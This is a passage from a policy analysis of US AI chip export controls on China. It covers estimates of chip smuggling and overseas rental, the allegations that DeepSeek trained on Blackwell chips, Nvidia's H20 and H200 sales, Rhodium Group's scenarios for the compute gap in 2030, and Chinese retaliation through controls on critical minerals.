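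Two months earlier, a senior US official had given a different account, alleging in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. Earlier reports had described smugglers dismantling thousands of Blackwells in third countries and moving them to China, a claim Nvidia called "farfetched", according to TechCentral.ie. Nobody has published proof that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but the allegation is technically plausible because the chips have special circuits for sparse attention, a way of reading long texts selectively that DeepSeek uses, as The Decoder noted.

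The same official said DeepSeek had probably relied on distillation, which usually means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic, both competitors, have made similar allegations. DeepSeek has answered this charge only for the earlier model. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company said it had not deliberately copied OpenAI's outputs, but that its web data would have included some text written by other AI models. If Chinese labs do depend on distillation, some of their apparent efficiency comes from the computing power American labs used to train the stronger models.

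In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek put V4 about three to six months behind the best American models on reasoning tests. V3 and R1 had roughly matched American models from about six months earlier, so the gap had not grown in fifteen months and may have shrunk. In late November, AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) described Chinese labs as "creeping ever closer".

Anyone who thinks the controls are working has to explain this. A lab needs less computing power to match an existing model than the leader needed to build it, but at the rate of progress RAND gives, a lab six months behind still needs about 60 per cent as much. Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. DeepSeek's ingenuity, distillation and the older Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally may account for some of the difference. The rest would have to come from smuggled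 chips or chips rented abroad.

### How many chips smugglers move

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate, that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. If each chip cost $30,000 to $60,000, including its share of the server, 67,000 to 133,000 chips a year would be smuggled at that rate, which is within Grunewald and Fist's range but below their median.

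Court cases reveal more about how chips are smuggled than about how many. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California with sending Nvidia chips to China for nearly three years through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers took a similar route under false paperwork. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators worked out each diversion months or years later from shipping and payment records.

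Inspections don't always help. In a 2026 case, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro filled a site with non-working replicas carrying copied labels and serial numbers, after the real machines had gone to China. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works. They also describe the Bureau of Industry and Security as short of money and reliant on outdated technology.

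The largest suspected diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers. US investigators suspect it of also sending Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Justice Department has since opened a criminal inquiry, and Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not put the company and six suspected affiliates on the Entity List until November 2026.

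Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to about $12 billion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). That is the maximum value of the chips that could have reached China through these deals. Many of the chips may have stayed in Malaysia, where Chinese companies could use them without importing them.

### Renting instead of smuggling

Until November 2026, US rules put much tighter limits on where chips could go than on who could use them. A Chinese lab could rent thousands of advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia and train a model on them from Beijing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October that chips rented abroad could make up about a third of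 China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

The new rule, which applies worldwide, requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, just over a third the size of the cluster that trained V3. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to get around the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings.

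Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion.

Chinese companies expect the US curbs to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the curbs set "everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely.

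Another lab, Z.AI, is already behind schedule on its next flagship model, but the delay was reported only a week after the rule took effect, so the rule probably didn't cause all of it. The larger companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. It may move up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals to Chinese suppliers, although those suppliers cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

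### What smuggling is evidence of

Smuggling shows that buyers can evade the rules, and that Chinese buyers will pay and take legal risks for chips they can't replace at home. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells shows China's "massive shortfall" of its own AI chips. The timing supports his claim, since large-scale smuggling took off only after Nvidia lost the right to sell the A800 and H800. Demand for Nvidia chips shows that Chinese alternatives are worse or scarcer now, but it doesn't show how long that will last.

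Both readings can be true, so the amount of smuggling matters. By the rough estimates from Huawei's case, China could have bought computing power equal to about 4.6 million H100s in 2026 and is making about 1.1 million, a shortfall of 3.5 million. The table shows how much of that shortfall different amounts of smuggling would fill. The first row uses the $1 billion quarter, assuming that smuggling continued at that rate for a year and that each chip was a Blackwell, with about two and a half times the computing power of an H100.

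| Smuggled in a year (H100-equivalents) | Share of home-made and smuggled total | Part of the shortfall filled |
|---|---|---|
| 170,000 to 330,000 | 13 to 23% | 5 to 10% |
| 1.1 million | 50% | 31% |
| 1.75 million | 61% | 50% |
| 3.5 million | 76% | 100% |

If replacing half of the shortfall counts as defeating the controls, smuggled chips would have to make up about 60 per cent of the computing power China adds in a year. If rented chips supply a third of the total, as the Institute for Progress thought they might, smuggling would need to supply only about 28 per cent. That would take around 320,000 Blackwells a year, which is more than twice the high end of the flow in the first row but within the "several hundred thousand" at the top of Grunewald and Fist's range. On the evidence so far, smuggling alone has probably not cancelled out the controls for China as a whole, but smuggling and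 renting together may have come much closer.

A single laboratory needs far fewer chips than China as a whole. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and the smuggling allegation about its later model involves thousands of Blackwells, a tiny share of China's total. If the allegation is true, smuggling on a scale too small to matter much nationally was enough to help one company stay within six months of the best American labs.

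## Whether the controls sped up Chinese self-reliance and provoked retaliation

The main argument that the controls backfired concerns what Chinese industry will be able to make later, rather than the smuggled and rented chips that help Chinese AI laboratories now. According to this argument, the controls gave Chinese firms a reason to replace American technology and a captive market for the replacements. The firms therefore advanced faster than they otherwise would have, and the argument holds that the industry they are building will outlast the delay the controls caused.

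### A motive and a captive market

China's motive for chip self-reliance is well documented. In April 2018 the United States cut the telecoms firm ZTE off from American parts. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said afterwards that "without microchips and operating systems, we can't compete competently". *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025), a Senate testimony, describes how Beijing then told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began removing American suppliers, although no significant US control applied to it at the time. The work took more than 800 full-time people at the company and its suppliers. YMTC's managers feared future controls, so an offer to lift the existing ones might not have stopped them.

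By 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was aiming for roughly 70 per cent self-sufficiency in chips by 2028. About 2,000 companies belong to the network around Huawei, and about 30 organisations are working on advanced lithography, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). The state chip fund's current third phase has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), but officials have been slow to spend it after earlier corruption scandals.

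The fund and the Made in China 2025 plan both predate the ZTE affair, so the government already wanted its own chip industry. American Affairs nevertheless rejects the common claim that China has "always" pursued self-reliance in chips, because Chinese factories had to compete at the cutting edge and were reluctant to rely on inferior domestic machines. Both accounts can be true if the government wanted self-reliance and the factories mostly didn't. In that case, the controls mattered because they took away the factories' alternative to domestic machines.

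### Did Chinese firms advance faster?

Some of the best statistical evidence comes from controls the United States imposed in 2007 on exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them before it took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group raised its research spending by 49.1 per cent and its patent applications by 41.3 per cent relative to the second. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, related patent applications more than quadrupled.

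This evidence supports the self-reliance argument, but patents measure effort better than success. The restricted firms' imports of the controlled goods from all countries combined fell by 55.4 per cent, and a patent count doesn't show whether they found adequate replacements. When deciding which products to drop, officials considered whether other countries could supply them, so the two groups of firms may have differed in ways that the comparison misses. Most goods on the 2007 list were also presumably easier to replace than an EUV machine.

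Allen objects that wanting to replace American technology does not mean China can do it. China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without any US export controls on that equipment. Its electric-car industry grew with foreign help. Tesla's Shanghai factory gets more than 95 per cent of its parts locally, and some of those suppliers now serve Tesla's competitors. For chips, Allen cites a 2024 Bernstein analysis that expected China to beat the targets it set in 2015 for design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concludes that the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls. The chip evidence is weaker than it looks, because Washington deliberately controlled the hardest technologies, where China would probably have advanced slowly even if the controls spurred it on.

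Huawei is a clearer case of the controls setting back self-reliance. In 2019, ahead of Nvidia, it had customers using its 7 nm AI chip. Beijing had ordered government agencies to replace all foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to supply them. Then the 2020 rules cut it off from TSMC, and it could not meet the demand. Its phone business collapsed at the same time. But Huawei's early success had depended on TSMC's manufacturing in Taiwan. The controls badly damaged a strong Chinese design business while giving it a reason to build up the manufacturing China lacked.

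The controls most plausibly sped up self-reliance among the Chinese companies that make chipmaking machines. American Affairs predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese chip factory will be able to use domestic machines for half of its equipment, which it says was inconceivable in 2022. But a factory can't run without the other half. *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that China's new immersion lithography machines, the kind of DUV machine used for 7 nm chips, were not ready for production in October 2026. Chiu argues that American and allied firms are speeding up the development of these machines by continuing to provide servicing.

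Chinese toolmakers have not had a fully captive market either. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, found that equipment exports from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose significantly after the United States imposed controls unilaterally, so some of the sales that Chinese toolmakers might have won probably went to other foreign suppliers. Tighter controls that closed this gap would deprive Chinese factories of machines, but they would also give Chinese toolmakers more of the captive customers they need.

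Market share is a poor guide to how much faster China's chip industry is advancing, because the domestic share also rises when imports fall. The research firm TrendForce projects that domestic chips will make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. If China made one chip for every four it imported, and imports then fell by three-quarters, the domestic share would rise from 20 to 50 per cent without any increase in Chinese production.

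Whether China's new chip industry ends up mattering more than the delay caused by the controls depends partly on when AI has its greatest effect. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, cites Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who expects the restrictions to help China win eventually unless AI has a big effect soon.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, thinks the United States should sell China chips so that Chinese firms keep relying on them. Developers write software for the chips they have. If they move to Huawei's chips, Huawei's software improves, and the next buyer has less reason to choose Nvidia. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia once earned a fifth or more of its revenue in China, so it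 would profit from this policy whether or not the argument is right.

One problem with the argument is that China's dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut off the supply, and the more believable that threat is, the more reason Beijing has to avoid becoming dependent.

Allen replies that no American policy would persuade Beijing to give up on replacing US chips. If the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, he argues, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. The comparison fits governments better than companies. Alibaba and Tencent care about price and performance, and nobody can copy an advanced Nvidia chip without a factory capable of making it. Selling chips to such companies might well keep them dependent, if Beijing let them buy.

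### What happened when Washington reopened sales

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of its H20 chips in the quarter to April 2025, before Washington stopped the sales. Washington allowed sales again in July, but China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that month over alleged security risks in the chip, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025.

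The H200 was a much better chip, and Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The first deliveries arrived in August 2026, after Beijing approved them case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). A week later, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

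Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, before it stopped shipping them. According to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne, several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so that stock would equal more than half of the computing power China is expected to produce domestically in 2026. But at $25,000 a chip, the bottom of Allen's price range for leading AI chips, $2.4 billion buys only 96,000, so the 600,000 figure may be too high, or Nvidia may have booked many of the sales elsewhere.

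These sales weaken the case for Huang's policy, because Washington can't make China dependent on chips that Beijing won't let in. They also suggest that Beijing will accept less computing power now to protect the market for domestic chips. But the sales came after eight years of American pressure, so they don't show what China would have done without it. Before 2022, Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best chips freely. The controls may have caused a change that lifting them can't reverse, which would support the claim that they sped up self-reliance but also make lifting them a poor remedy.

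The offer was also unreliable. Washington had stopped and restarted H20 sales within a few months, and Tech Policy Press argues that companies can't build billion-dollar businesses on technology they might lose at the next rule change. Lawfare warns that such reversals could give China intermittent access to American technology while weakening US firms' incentive to invest. A permanently open market might have kept more Chinese buyers, but no administration can guarantee that its successors will keep the market open.

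### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how the computing power installed in the United States would compare with the total available to Chinese firms under two US policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese firms rent American computing power through the big US cloud companies. Under the strict one, Washington enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

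| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip growth | 2030, strong Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap from 6x to 12x in 2027. After that, Chinese chip production matters more and more. Rhodium Group varies that production separately under each policy, so the table doesn't show whether the policy itself would change it. If it wouldn't, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in 2030 whether production growth is strong or weak. If strict enforcement caused strong growth and the looser policy led to weak growth, the gap would be 5x under both. But if strict enforcement kept chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories and so held production down, the right comparison might be 17x with 3x.

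So the pairing most favourable to the backfire view produces a tie in China's computing power in 2030, after several years in which strict enforcement has kept China further behind. Under the looser policy, China would rent some of that computing power from American companies, and Washington could cut it off, whereas under the strict policy far more of it would be Chinese-made and production might still be growing quickly. On these figures, the controls could leave China with more computing power only after 2030. That may be too late to matter if, as some expect, AI systems that build their own successors soon give the leading country a decisive advantage. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two.

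### Chinese retaliation

China has also responded to American measures with its own export restrictions. The dates help distinguish its responses to chip controls from its responses to tariffs.

| Chinese measure | Closest earlier US or allied measure | Link to chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 30 June 2023: Dutch rules on chipmaking machines | Probable |
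| 3 December 2024: ban on selling both metals to the US | 2 December 2024: US rules on HBM and chipmaking machines | Strong |
| 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 April 2025: worldwide US tariffs | Weak |
| 9 October 2025: wider rare earth controls | 29 September 2025: Entity List extended to subsidiaries | Partial |
| 16 October 2026: draft controls on 23 AI technologies | No obvious trigger | Weak |

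Gallium and germanium are metals used in chips and military electronics, and China produces most of the world's supply. China's December 2024 ban came one day after the American rules, and no other dispute explains the timing so well. The evidence of retaliation is weaker for the October 2022 controls, the broadest American ones. China restricted the two metals nine months later, just after the Dutch published their rules.

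China's restrictions on rare earths, which go into magnets for cars and weapons, involve more than the dispute over chips. The April 2025 restrictions came two days after President Trump's tariffs. Washington stopped H20 sales later that month, so that decision can't have caused the restrictions.

China's measures in October 2025 are harder to classify as retaliation for the chip controls. Washington had just extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half-owned by listed companies, which added more than 20,000 firms. The Wire China (2025) put the list at the centre of that month's sudden worsening of relations. The change affected many industries besides chips, and Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at the end of the month, so both governments had a reason to adopt measures they could trade away. But Beijing's new rules singled out rare earths used to make chips at 14 nm or below,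 close to the limit in Washington's own chip controls. China's commerce ministry also blacklisted TechInsights that month over its reporting that TSMC had made chips designed by Huawei.

China's draft AI controls of October 2026 cover technologies for models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. They came a month before the US rule on rented chips, so they were not a response to it, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Chinese scientists had proposed a list of restrictions covering 63 technology sectors that June, according to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026). China may now be building an export control system that it would keep regardless of what Washington does next.

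China had used this kind of pressure before the chip controls existed, when it cut its rare earth export quotas in 2010. Liu and colleagues cite research finding that those cuts encouraged alternative supply and innovation in other countries. China's countermeasures therefore carry much the same risk of backfiring as the American controls.

Retaliation has probably already weakened the controls. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October 2025, Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries and Beijing suspended its new rare earth restrictions. Less than six weeks later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied for months to sell chips there. Rhodium expects concern about Chinese retaliation to keep discouraging Washington from fully enforcing the controls, which would rule out the 12x gap in its strict scenario.
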